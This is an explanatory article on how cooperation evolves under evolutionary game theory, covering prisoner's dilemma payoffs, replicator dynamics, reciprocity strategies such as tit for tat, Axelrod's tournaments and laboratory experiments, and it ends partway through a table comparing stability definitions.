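# Whether cooperation survives as an evolutionary strategy, and why trust differs between societies

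## Why does defection pay when others cooperate?

In biology and economics, cooperation means giving something up to provide others with a larger benefit. Examples range from cells that give up their own reproduction inside a body to citizens who vote, recycle and pay their taxes. Such behaviour is common, but it is hard to see why it lasts. A defector, who takes the benefits without contributing, does better than those who contribute. If successful behaviour spreads through offspring or imitation, defection should spread until no cooperation is left. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton began *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) by observing that the problem had troubled evolutionary theorists since Darwin's day.

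The main tool for studying this problem is evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized in 1973 with a paper on fighting between animals. Social scientists have since applied the theory to people, where "evolution" usually means a change in habits and norms rather than genes. Theorists have found conditions under which cooperation can persist, such as repeated dealings between the same partners, reputations that carry over from one partner to the next, and punishment of those who do not contribute. Experimenters have tested these conditions on people playing for real money. Their work also bears on why strangers cooperate much more readily in some societies than in others, and why generalized trust (the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted) varies so much between countries.

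### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known model of the problem, the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it a story. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Whatever the other prisoner does, testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence. But if both reason this way, each serves two years instead of the one year they would have served by staying silent.

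Game theorists use letters for the four payoffs. T is the temptation payoff, for defecting against a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many definitions also require that T + S be less than 2R, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

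The donation game is a simple special case. Each player chooses whether to pay a cost c that gives the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. As Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, set it out, this makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, your own payoff looks like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
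|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both columns, because what you receive depends only on the other player, and your choice determines only whether you give up 1. In a single anonymous meeting, then, a player who cares only about the payoff has no reason to cooperate, even if they are certain that the other player will.

Suppose a large population plays this game in random pairs, and a share x of the people cooperate. Everyone meets a cooperator with probability x, so everyone receives 3x on average. Cooperators also give up 1, so they earn 3x − 1 while defectors earn 3x. When 90 per cent cooperate, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7. When only 10 per cent do, cooperators earn −0.7 and defectors 0.3. Defectors are always ahead by 1, but a defector in the second population is far worse off than a cooperator in the first.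 The population's average payoff is 2x, so it falls as defectors spread.

In a small population the gap is a little wider, because cooperators cannot receive their own help. If eleven people all play each other, each cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than each defector does, and the average gap per game rises from 1 to 1.3.

### How strategies spread

To say where the population goes from here, one needs a rule that turns payoffs into growth. The usual choice is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. It makes the growth rate of a strategy's share equal to the difference between that strategy's payoff and the population average. For two strategies, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show, it reduces to

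dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff to cooperators − payoff to defectors).

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare. In the donation game the payoff difference is always −1, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative for any mixture. Start with 99 per cent cooperators. After about 4.6 units of time half of them are gone, and after 9.2 units only 1 per cent of the population still cooperates. The average payoff has meanwhile dropped from 1.98 to 0.02. (The unit is arbitrary: it depends on how quickly payoffs translate into offspring or imitators.)

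Defection can spread through imitation, without genes or clever players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a learning rule that produces the same equation. Each person compares payoffs with someone picked at random and, if the other person did better, switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses, so a population of only cooperators would stay that way until the first defector appeared. In more complicated games, the choice of learning rule can change the result, but for the prisoner's dilemma in a large, randomly mixing population, most of the rules that theorists have studied lead to defection.

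A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the donation game, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

Nash equilibrium is a slightly weak test of evolutionary stability, because it allows ties. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, and 1 each otherwise. "Everyone plays B" is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone A-player earns 1 like everybody else. But A is then a neutral mutant, a new strategy that earns as much as the resident one, so selection doesn't remove it and it can spread by chance. Once there are enough A-players for some of them to meet each other, they earn 2 when they do, and A replaces B.

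Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy closes this gap. A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if, against every possible mutant, one of two things is true:

- the resident earns more against the resident than the mutant does; or
- the two tie against the resident, and the resident earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, once common, drives out any mutant that is rare enough. Defection is stable because a defector earns 0 against another defector, while a cooperator earns −1. It is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A population of defectors earns nothing, but it persists because no one can do better by being the only one to cooperate.

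### The same problem in groups

Taxes and neighbourhood watches involve more than two people, so experimenters model them with the public goods game, in which contributions are multiplied and shared equally among the group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) put participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whether or not they had contributed. The group therefore received 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the giver got back only 0.4 and so lost 0.6.

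If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each member earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone defector among three full contributors keeps 20 and collects 24 from the project, 44 in all, and leaves the other three with 24 each. The full set of choices for one member, taking contributions as all or nothing, is this:

| Other members who contribute | You contribute 20 | You keep 20 |
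|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 |
| One | 16 | 28 |
| Two | 24 | 36 |
| Three | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a member earns 12 more tokens by keeping them all than by contributing them all. This is the donation game with more players. A full contribution leaves the giver 12 tokens worse off, after counting the giver's own share of the return, while the other three members receive a total of 24.

Players gain by defecting here because each token they contribute returns only 0.4 tokens to them. If it returned more than one, they would earn more by contributing, whatever the others did. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) point out in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that even then, a defector would finish ahead of the contributors in the same group. But whether a strategy spreads depends on how its users do on average across all groups, so contributors can do better overall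 even if defectors finish ahead within each mixed group.

### What has to change for cooperators to get ahead

In the calculation so far, cooperators and defectors receive the same amount of help. Random mixing guarantees it. Drop that assumption, and let a cooperator's partner cooperate with probability p while a defector's partner cooperates with a lower probability q. Cooperators now earn bp − c and defectors earn bq. Write r for the difference p − q. Cooperators are ahead whenever

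rb > c.

The quantity r measures assortment, the degree to which help goes to those who help. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third for cooperation to spread. In a population that is half cooperators, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5 under random pairing. If cooperators meet other cooperators 70 per cent of the time and defectors meet them only 30 per cent of the time, cooperators earn 1.1 and defectors 0.9, and cooperation spreads. The corresponding requirement in the four-player public goods game is demanding, since contributors must find, on average, at least 1.5 more contributors among their three companions than defectors do. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* checks the general rule by simulating individuals that move about and form groups. Cooperators became more common when rb was greater than c, with r measured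 from the groups that formed.

Doebeli and Hauert regard assortment of this kind as the essential feature of any mechanism that promotes cooperation. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, likewise argue that a mechanism must make cooperators receive help more often. Cooperation depends on who receives help, and the helpers need not share a gene. Fletcher and Doebeli illustrate this with a deliberately artificial case in which two different genes, A and B, each cause bacteria to help. An experimenter always pairs A-carriers with B-carriers, and defectors with one another. No A-carrier ever helps another A-carrier, yet both genes spread and the defectors die out.

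Outside thought experiments, kinship and population structure are the two classic sources of assortment. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping kin often benefits its own copies. Hamilton's rule is the inequality above with r as genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. At a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the rule favours helping a sibling (1.5 against 1) but not a cousin (0.375 against 1). In a structured population, where individuals interact only with their neighbours and strategies spread locally, cooperators form clusters and help each other inside them, although defectors still exploit them at the edges. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues) analyses large networks in which payoffs have only a weak effect on fitness. If a random individual dies and its neighbours compete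 to fill the empty place, cooperation is favoured when b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. A ratio of 3 is therefore enough on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a grid where everyone has four. The result depends on how strategies spread. If individuals survive and imitate their neighbours instead, the ratio must exceed the number of neighbours plus two, so 3 is too low even on a ring. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, defectors always have the advantage.

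Kinship and small neighbourhoods create little assortment in human society, where people deal daily with non-relatives and with far more than two neighbours. Conditional behaviour can create assortment without either, as when a player helps only partners who helped in an earlier round. The remaining way to sustain cooperation is to punish defection. In the donation game, any expected penalty above 1 gives defectors a lower payoff than cooperators, but someone has to give up part of their own payoff to punish them.

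### Snowdrifts and stag hunts

Only some problems of cooperation are prisoner's dilemmas. In *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2009), the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes two men in a rowboat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each wants to row whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, the boat goes in circles unless both row. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when each man has a pair of oars again and no dinner is waiting, because each would then rather let the other do the work.

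The order of the four payoffs tells these situations apart. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) compares the outcomes under the replicator equation with random mixing:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | All defect |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | A stable mixture |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
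| Harmony game | R > T > S > P | All cooperate |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Clearing it is worth b to each of them, and the work costs c, or c/2 each if they share it. A driver does best by sitting in the car while the other digs, but if the other won't dig, digging alone is better than spending the night there. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone digger earns 2, while two drivers who both stay in their cars earn 0. Cooperators therefore do well when they are rare, and the population settles at 80 per cent cooperators. Everyone then earns an average of 2.4, less than the 2.5 they would earn if all of them dug. Doebeli and Hauert warn that mechanisms that help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, such as spatial structure, may not help them in the snowdrift game.

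It is often unclear whether animals that cooperate in nature are in a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game, because researchers have seldom measured the payoffs well enough to tell.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a hunter abandons the group's deer hunt to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) treats it as a prototype of the social contract. Suppose a hare is worth 2 to anyone who hunts one, a share of the stag is worth 3, and a stag hunter whose partner goes after hares gets nothing. Nobody is tempted to cheat a reliable partner, because 3 is more than 2, but hunters may doubt that their partners are reliable. Hunting stag yields more on average than hunting hare only if more than two thirds of the population do it, and both "all stag" and "all hare" are evolutionarily stable. A population therefore ends up hunting only stag if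 it starts with 70 per cent stag hunters, but only hare if it starts with 60 per cent.

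## When does repeated play make cooperation pay?

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping a non-relative if that person is likely to help in return. His example was a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless a passer-by jumps in. One rescue in twenty fails, and both men drown. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from the risk. But if the rescued man later does the same for the rescuer, each has swapped a one-in-two chance of dying for a chance of about one in ten. For the exchange to last, people have to stop helping those who don't help back, so they must meet repeatedly, recognize each other and remember what happened. Cooperation that depends on how a partner has treated you is called direct reciprocity.

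Axelrod and Hamilton modeled the idea as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. A game therefore lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Players can base each move on what happened earlier. The best-known such strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

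### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. He asked game theorists, and later also readers of computer magazines, for programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, which won the first tournament of 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63 entries. Entrants to the second tournament knew the results of the first, but the length of each match was no longer known in advance.

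Tit for tat came first without ever outscoring a partner within a match, because a player can outscore its partner only by defecting more often, and tit for tat never does. It won because most of its partners ended up cooperating with it, while programs that tried to exploit others fell into long stretches of mutual defection. Axelrod advised players to keep things simple, never defect first, retaliate when the partner defects, return to cooperation when the partner does, and not mind if the partner does equally well.

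Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate variant that could break out of mutual retaliation, won 31 per cent. The field suited both, since three quarters of all moves were cooperative and many entrants had designed their programs to work well with tit for tat. In a much more varied field of 272 strategies, programs trained by computer took most of the top places. Borufsen's entry came sixteenth, the highest of the original 63.

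A tournament measures how well a strategy does against a fixed set of opponents. In an evolving population, the opponents change as successful strategies spread, so it matters whether tit for tat can spread when it is rare and keep defectors out once it is common.

### How likely must another round be?

Take a population in which everyone plays either tit for tat or constant defection. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and earn b − c each time. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b once and nothing afterwards. For b = 3 and c = 1, the expected totals over a whole game are these:

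| You | Your partner | Your total | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | (b − c)/(1 − δ) | 4 | 20 |
| Constant defection | Tit for tat | b | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | Constant defection | −c | −1 | −1 |
| Constant defection | Constant defection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When nearly everyone plays tit for tat, a defector does no better than the others if (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

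δ ≥ c/b.

In the running example, the chance of another round must be at least one third. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation leads to the same condition. The player gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, by cooperating while the partner retaliates.

This is the assortment rule rb > c from the one-shot game, with r = δ. Among tit-for-tat players, a cooperator receives help in every round, but a defector receives it only in the first, which is a fraction 1 − δ of an average game. The difference in how often they receive help is r = 1 − (1 − δ) = δ.

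### How can tit for tat get started among defectors?

A lone tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors earns −1 per game while everyone else earns 0. Suppose instead that a share x of the population plays tit for tat and that pairs form at random. Tit-for-tat players earn x(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − x)c, and defectors earn xb. Tit for tat is ahead when

x > c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 50 per cent at δ = 0.5 but only about 5.6 per cent at δ = 0.9. The share of cooperators grows if it starts above the threshold and shrinks if it starts below. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with payoffs ordered R > T > P > S. At δ = 0.5, the table gives R = 4, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −1.

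Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that tit-for-tat players don't need to reach the threshold in the population as a whole if they cluster. If a handful of them in a very large population play a fraction r of their games with each other, defectors hardly ever meet them and earn about 0. At δ = 0.9 the tit-for-tat players average 20r − (1 − r), which is positive when r exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The general condition is r > c(1 − δ)/(b − cδ).

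| δ | Share of the population needed under random pairing | Share of their games that a few clustered players must play with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.8% |

Clustering helps cooperators most when games are short. At δ = 0.5, a few cooperating families or neighbours can outperform defectors if they play one game in five among themselves. With random pairing, cooperators would have to make up half the population to do so.

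In a finite population, a few tit-for-tat players can also reach the threshold by chance, even though selection is against them at first. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) works out when this is likely enough to matter, using a neutral mutant for comparison. A neutral mutant eventually takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. If the population is large and payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, a single tit-for-tat mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one when its threshold share is below one third. In the running example, that requires δ above 0.6.

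The one third comes from averaging tit for tat's advantage or disadvantage over all the shares it passes through as it spreads from one player to the whole population. Low shares count more in this average because the mutants have to get past them to reach higher ones, and the result equals the advantage at a share of exactly one third. In a population of 100, a mutant that passes the test takes over only slightly more often than one time in a hundred.

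### What if the players know when the game ends?

All of this assumes that there may always be another round. Suppose instead that both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so defecting gains 1, just as in a single meeting. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they should defect from the first round on.

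Selection can produce the same unravelling without anyone reasoning it through. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a mutant who defects only in round ten earns 21 against them instead of 20. Once these mutants have taken over, everyone earns 18, and a newcomer who defects in the last two rounds earns 19. An uncertain ending prevents this, because players never know which round is the last.

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared games with a random ending to games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length, and players cooperated more when the ending was random. But when players know which round is last, cooperation unravels slowly over many games, rather than at once as the argument suggests. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2024), asked players what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally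 accurate, though an earlier version of the paper reports that players tended to underestimate how many others were using less cooperative strategies. Someone who expects a partner to cooperate until round nine has good reason to cooperate until about round eight.

### The folk theorem

With an uncertain ending and a high enough δ, mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, but so can many other outcomes. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players could produce it by some pattern of moves. If a feasible pair gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile partner, some Nash equilibrium produces it when δ is high enough. In the donation game, a player can always guarantee at least 0 by defecting, so any feasible pair with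 two positive payoffs qualifies.

Some of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round and Bob only in every other round. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann averages 0.5 per round and Bob 2.5. If each responds to any departure from this pattern by defecting for good, then in a long enough game neither gains by departing, because even Ann's 0.5 is better than the 0 each gets when both defect.

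Other equilibria are even-handed but wasteful. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe simple strategies that give every possible partner the same long-run average. For the running example, their formula yields this one:

- cooperate if you defected last time and your partner cooperated;
- defect if you cooperated and your partner defected;
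- toss a coin if you both made the same move.

A player can use a strategy that fixes the partner's average payoff at exactly 1 per round, whatever the partner does. If both players use it, they are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy, yet each earns half of what steady cooperation would bring.

The folk theorem therefore rules out very little. It shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than constant defection, which is an equilibrium at every δ. It also does not show that a cooperative equilibrium would survive evolution, because neutral mutants can still enter a population playing a Nash equilibrium.

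### What happens when players make mistakes?

Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 1 per round instead of 2. Another mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also lock them into mutual defection. If mistakes are rare, even as rare as one in a thousand moves, and the game goes on long enough, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, and the average is again (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.

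Knight and colleagues tested this on Axelrod's second tournament by flipping one move in a hundred. The overall rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Many entrants would surely have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included mistakes. The theoretical study *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that for fixed rules that respond only to the partner's last move, such as tit for tat, any error rate above zero removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. Fixed rules that also take account of the player's own last move keep that advantage as long as errors are rare.

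One of several repairs theorists have proposed is generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation but lets some defections pass. If the player forgives a fraction f of defections, a constant defector earns 3f per round in a long game and a cooperator earns 2, so f must stay below two thirds for cooperation to pay. The general limit is 1 − c/b in long games and 1 − c/(δb) in games short enough for the ending to matter, or 63 per cent at δ = 0.9. At a forgiveness rate of two thirds, an accidental defection leads to an average of only half a retaliation before cooperation resumes.

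In contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, players keep track of who is in the wrong. A player who defects without provocation loses their good standing and regains it by cooperating. Players cooperate unless they are in good standing and their partner is not. After an accidental defection, the culprit cooperates and accepts one retaliation, and then both players return to cooperating. This works only if they agree on what happened. If one wrongly believes that the other defected, each soon sees the other's retaliation as unprovoked, and they take turns punishing each other as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

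Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, needs no such bookkeeping. A player repeats their last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and changes it otherwise. This means they cooperate whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After an accidental defection, the defector has done well and defects again, while the other player has done badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly, so both return to cooperation. The same thing happens after a misunderstanding.

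The drawback of win-stay, lose-shift is that a single round of mutual defection is a weak punishment. Someone who defects against a player using it gets T and then P, instead of R twice. Boerlijst and colleagues show that, when mistakes are rare, the strategy is evolutionarily stable only if T + δP < R + δR. In the donation game this means δ > c/(b − c), which is possible only if b is more than twice c. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed one half, compared with one third for tit for tat.

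| Strategy | After an accidental defection | After a misread move | Against a constant defector in a long game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Alternating retaliation | Alternating retaliation | Loses 1, once |
| Generous tit for tat (forgiving two thirds) | Soon recovers | Soon recovers | Loses 0.67 per round |
| Contrite tit for tat | Recovers after one retaliation | Alternating retaliation | Loses 1, once |
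| Win-stay, lose-shift | Recovers after mutual defection | Recovers after mutual defection | Loses 0.5 per round |

The two strategies that cope with both kinds of mistake are poor at starting cooperation because defectors keep exploiting them, as the last column shows. A stricter strategy has to thin out the defectors first. Contrite tit for tat can do that and also recover from its own slips. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that began with only defectors, at a temptation payoff too high for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. Contrite tit for tat or close variants took over in 79 of them. However, players in these simulations made mistakes only in carrying out their own moves and never misread a partner's.

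### How do people play repeated games?

Experimenters recreate an uncertain ending by letting a random draw decide, after every round, whether the game continues. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Participants played a whole series of games, usually with a new partner each time. From these data Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round under one particular set of payoffs, which happens to be the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a different scale:

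| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners take little account of how long the game is likely to last. As players gain experience, cooperation falls where δ is well below the critical value of one third and rises where δ is far above it. This explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one game under each set of conditions, found that repetition had only a weak effect.

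Theory predicts that cooperation will fail when δ is too low to make it an equilibrium, and it largely does. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) that cooperation under these conditions fell to low levels as players gained experience. Across the pooled experiments, 14 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent when it could.

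But 49 per cent is far from universal cooperation, and cooperation rates vary widely among conditions that satisfy the equilibrium test. The threshold share is a better guide, and here it measures how confident a player must be of meeting a reciprocator before cooperation is worth the risk. When it was at most one half, 56 per cent cooperated at the start of the seventh game, compared with 16 per cent when it was higher. But cooperation reaches high levels only when the threshold is very low. Two of the experimental conditions had the same δ of 0.875, but in one of them a player who cooperated with a defector lost far more, which raised the threshold from about 5 to 35 per cent. Cooperation was 86 per cent at the lower threshold and only about a third at the higher one.

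Players also learn from the partners and game lengths they happen to get. Those whose last partner opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game that way, usually with a different person. Players whose previous game had lasted 15 rounds were about 6 points more likely to cooperate than those whose game had lasted five, although most had a fair idea of the expected length. Near the threshold, a few early encounters could therefore push a group towards or away from cooperation.

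People who cooperate in repeated games seem to do so mostly for strategic reasons. When cooperation can be an equilibrium, people who give more money away in a one-sided sharing task are no more likely to cooperate in the repeated game. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens (2012), players could choose one move for if the current round was the last and another for if it was not. They defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner would.

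Three strategies account for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies: constant defection, tit for tat, and "grim", which means cooperating until the partner first defects and then defecting for good. As the threshold would suggest, constant defection becomes less common as δ rises. In one experiment with a strong temptation to defect, players had to specify their strategies in full, and cooperation could be an equilibrium only when δ was above 0.72. At δ = 0.75, the threshold share was still about 80 per cent, and 47 per cent of players chose constant defection while 20 per cent chose tit for tat or grim. At δ = 0.9, the threshold share was about 22 per cent, and 14 per cent chose constant defection while 56 per cent chose tit for tat or grim. Very few people in any of these studies used win-stay, lose-shift, although it does well in theory.

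People become more forgiving when accidents can happen, but they don't do it by adopting the strategies that theorists favour. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran games in which each move had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite. Many players waited for two or three defections in a row before they retaliated, or required more than one cooperative move before they cooperated again. Lenient or forgiving strategies, including tit for tat, accounted for 74 per cent of play, up from 47 per cent in a version without accidents, although tit for tat itself became less common.

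Leniency can help cooperation as much as better information does. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) studied games in which each player sees only an unreliable signal of what the other did. In theory, players can sustain cooperation more easily if their signals are correlated, because each then has some idea of what the other has seen. Many participants adapted their strategies to the correlation, but participants with correlated signals cooperated no more than those with independent signals, who were slower to punish and so kept cooperation just as high.

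## Can any cooperative strategy resist every invader?

Tit for tat keeps out constant defectors when another round is likely enough, but an evolutionarily stable strategy has to drive out every possible mutant. A mutant that always cooperates survives among tit-for-tat players because it earns exactly what they earn. Nobody defects, so nobody retaliates.

Constant defection is evolutionarily stable in a single meeting but has the same weakness in the repeated game. A player using suspicious tit for tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move. Among constant defectors, this player never sees a cooperative move to copy, so they defect throughout and earn 0 like everyone else.

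Such ties are unavoidable if players never make mistakes. A pure strategy, one that never randomizes, specifies a move for every possible history of play. But two players who use the same pure strategy produce only one history when they play each other. A mutant whose moves differ only after histories that never occur earns the same payoff as they do.

### Why is no strategy evolutionarily stable?

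Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every pure strategy is vulnerable, because a mutant that only ties with the resident strategy can still outperform it once other mutants are present.

Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and that a few players in a tit-for-tat population use tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. They earn 20 per game, like everyone else. Then a few suspicious tit-for-tat players appear, who defect in the first round and afterwards copy their opponent's previous move. When one of them meets a tit-for-tat player, the two take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player earns only about 8.9. A player using tit for two tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection, so both sides cooperate from the second round on, and the player earns 17. As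 long as suspicious players keep appearing, tit for two tats spreads while tit for tat declines.

Any pure strategy can likewise be invaded if games are long enough. Some histories of play never occur when residents play each other. A rare mutant can bring about one of these histories and then reward the opposite of the move a resident would make next. Another mutant that makes this opposite move, but otherwise behaves like the resident, then earns more than the resident. *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Farrell and Ware, 1989) extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies. Axelrod had based his case for reciprocity partly on its evolutionary stability, and Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that several of his claims were in doubt.

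### How do defectors get in?

If tit for two tats replaces tit for tat, the population still cooperates. Unconditional cooperators are more dangerous. Since they tie with tit for tat, their share y of the population rises and falls by chance. A defector earns b/(1 − δ) from each unconditional cooperator, but only b from each tit-for-tat player. A rare defector therefore does better than everyone else when

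y > 1 − c/(δb).

At δ = 0.9 this limit is 63 per cent, which is also the largest share of defections that generous tit-for-tat players can forgive. The two limits are equal because a defector gains as much from a few partners who always forgive as from many who sometimes forgive.

Once defectors get in, the unconditional cooperators disappear fastest. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 5.6 per cent of the population by then, they drive the defectors out again; otherwise, defection takes over.

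García and van Veelen call this route an indirect invasion, because defectors could not have entered a pure tit-for-tat population directly. They also describe a route back to cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat can drift into a population of constant defectors because it earns the same payoff as they do. Suppose a mutant then appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner afterwards. At δ = 0.9, it loses 1.9 per game against a constant defector. But a suspicious player copies its first cooperative move, so both cooperate from the second round on and the mutant earns 17. The mutant can spread once about 10 per cent of the population plays suspicious tit for tat.

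| δ | Share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors in | Share of suspicious players that lets cooperators back in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 10% |

Longer games make it harder for a population to leave cooperation and easier to return to it, but leaving always remains possible. García and van Veelen proved earlier that when games are long enough, populations can leave every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in this way. Populations should therefore cycle between cooperation and defection.

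They checked this with simulations that used the running example's payoffs, plus one point per round, and δ = 0.75. Each strategy was a machine with a list of states. Each state had a move and a rule for choosing the next state based on the partner's move. Tit for tat needs two states, and constant defection needs one. Mutations could add or delete a state, or change a move or a rule, so evolution could eventually reach any machine of any size. The populations alternated between high and low cooperation. In populations of more than 500, over 80 per cent of departures from an equilibrium were indirect invasions, and at a size of 1,000 the share was as high as 100 per cent.

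García and van Veelen argue that greater intelligence would not end the cycles, because the theory covers all deterministic strategies, however sophisticated. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how clever the strategies are.

### Do weaker definitions or mistakes restore stability?

The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak replied that Boyd and Lorberbaum had set the standard too high, since no strategy can meet it in any nontrivial game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares the rival definitions. All of them require that no mutant earn more against the resident than the resident earns against itself. They differ in what else they demand if a mutant ties:

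| Definition | Further condition if a mutant ties | Tit for tat at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | None | Passes |
| Bendor and Swistak | The resident earns at least as much against the mutant as the mutant earns against itself | Passes |
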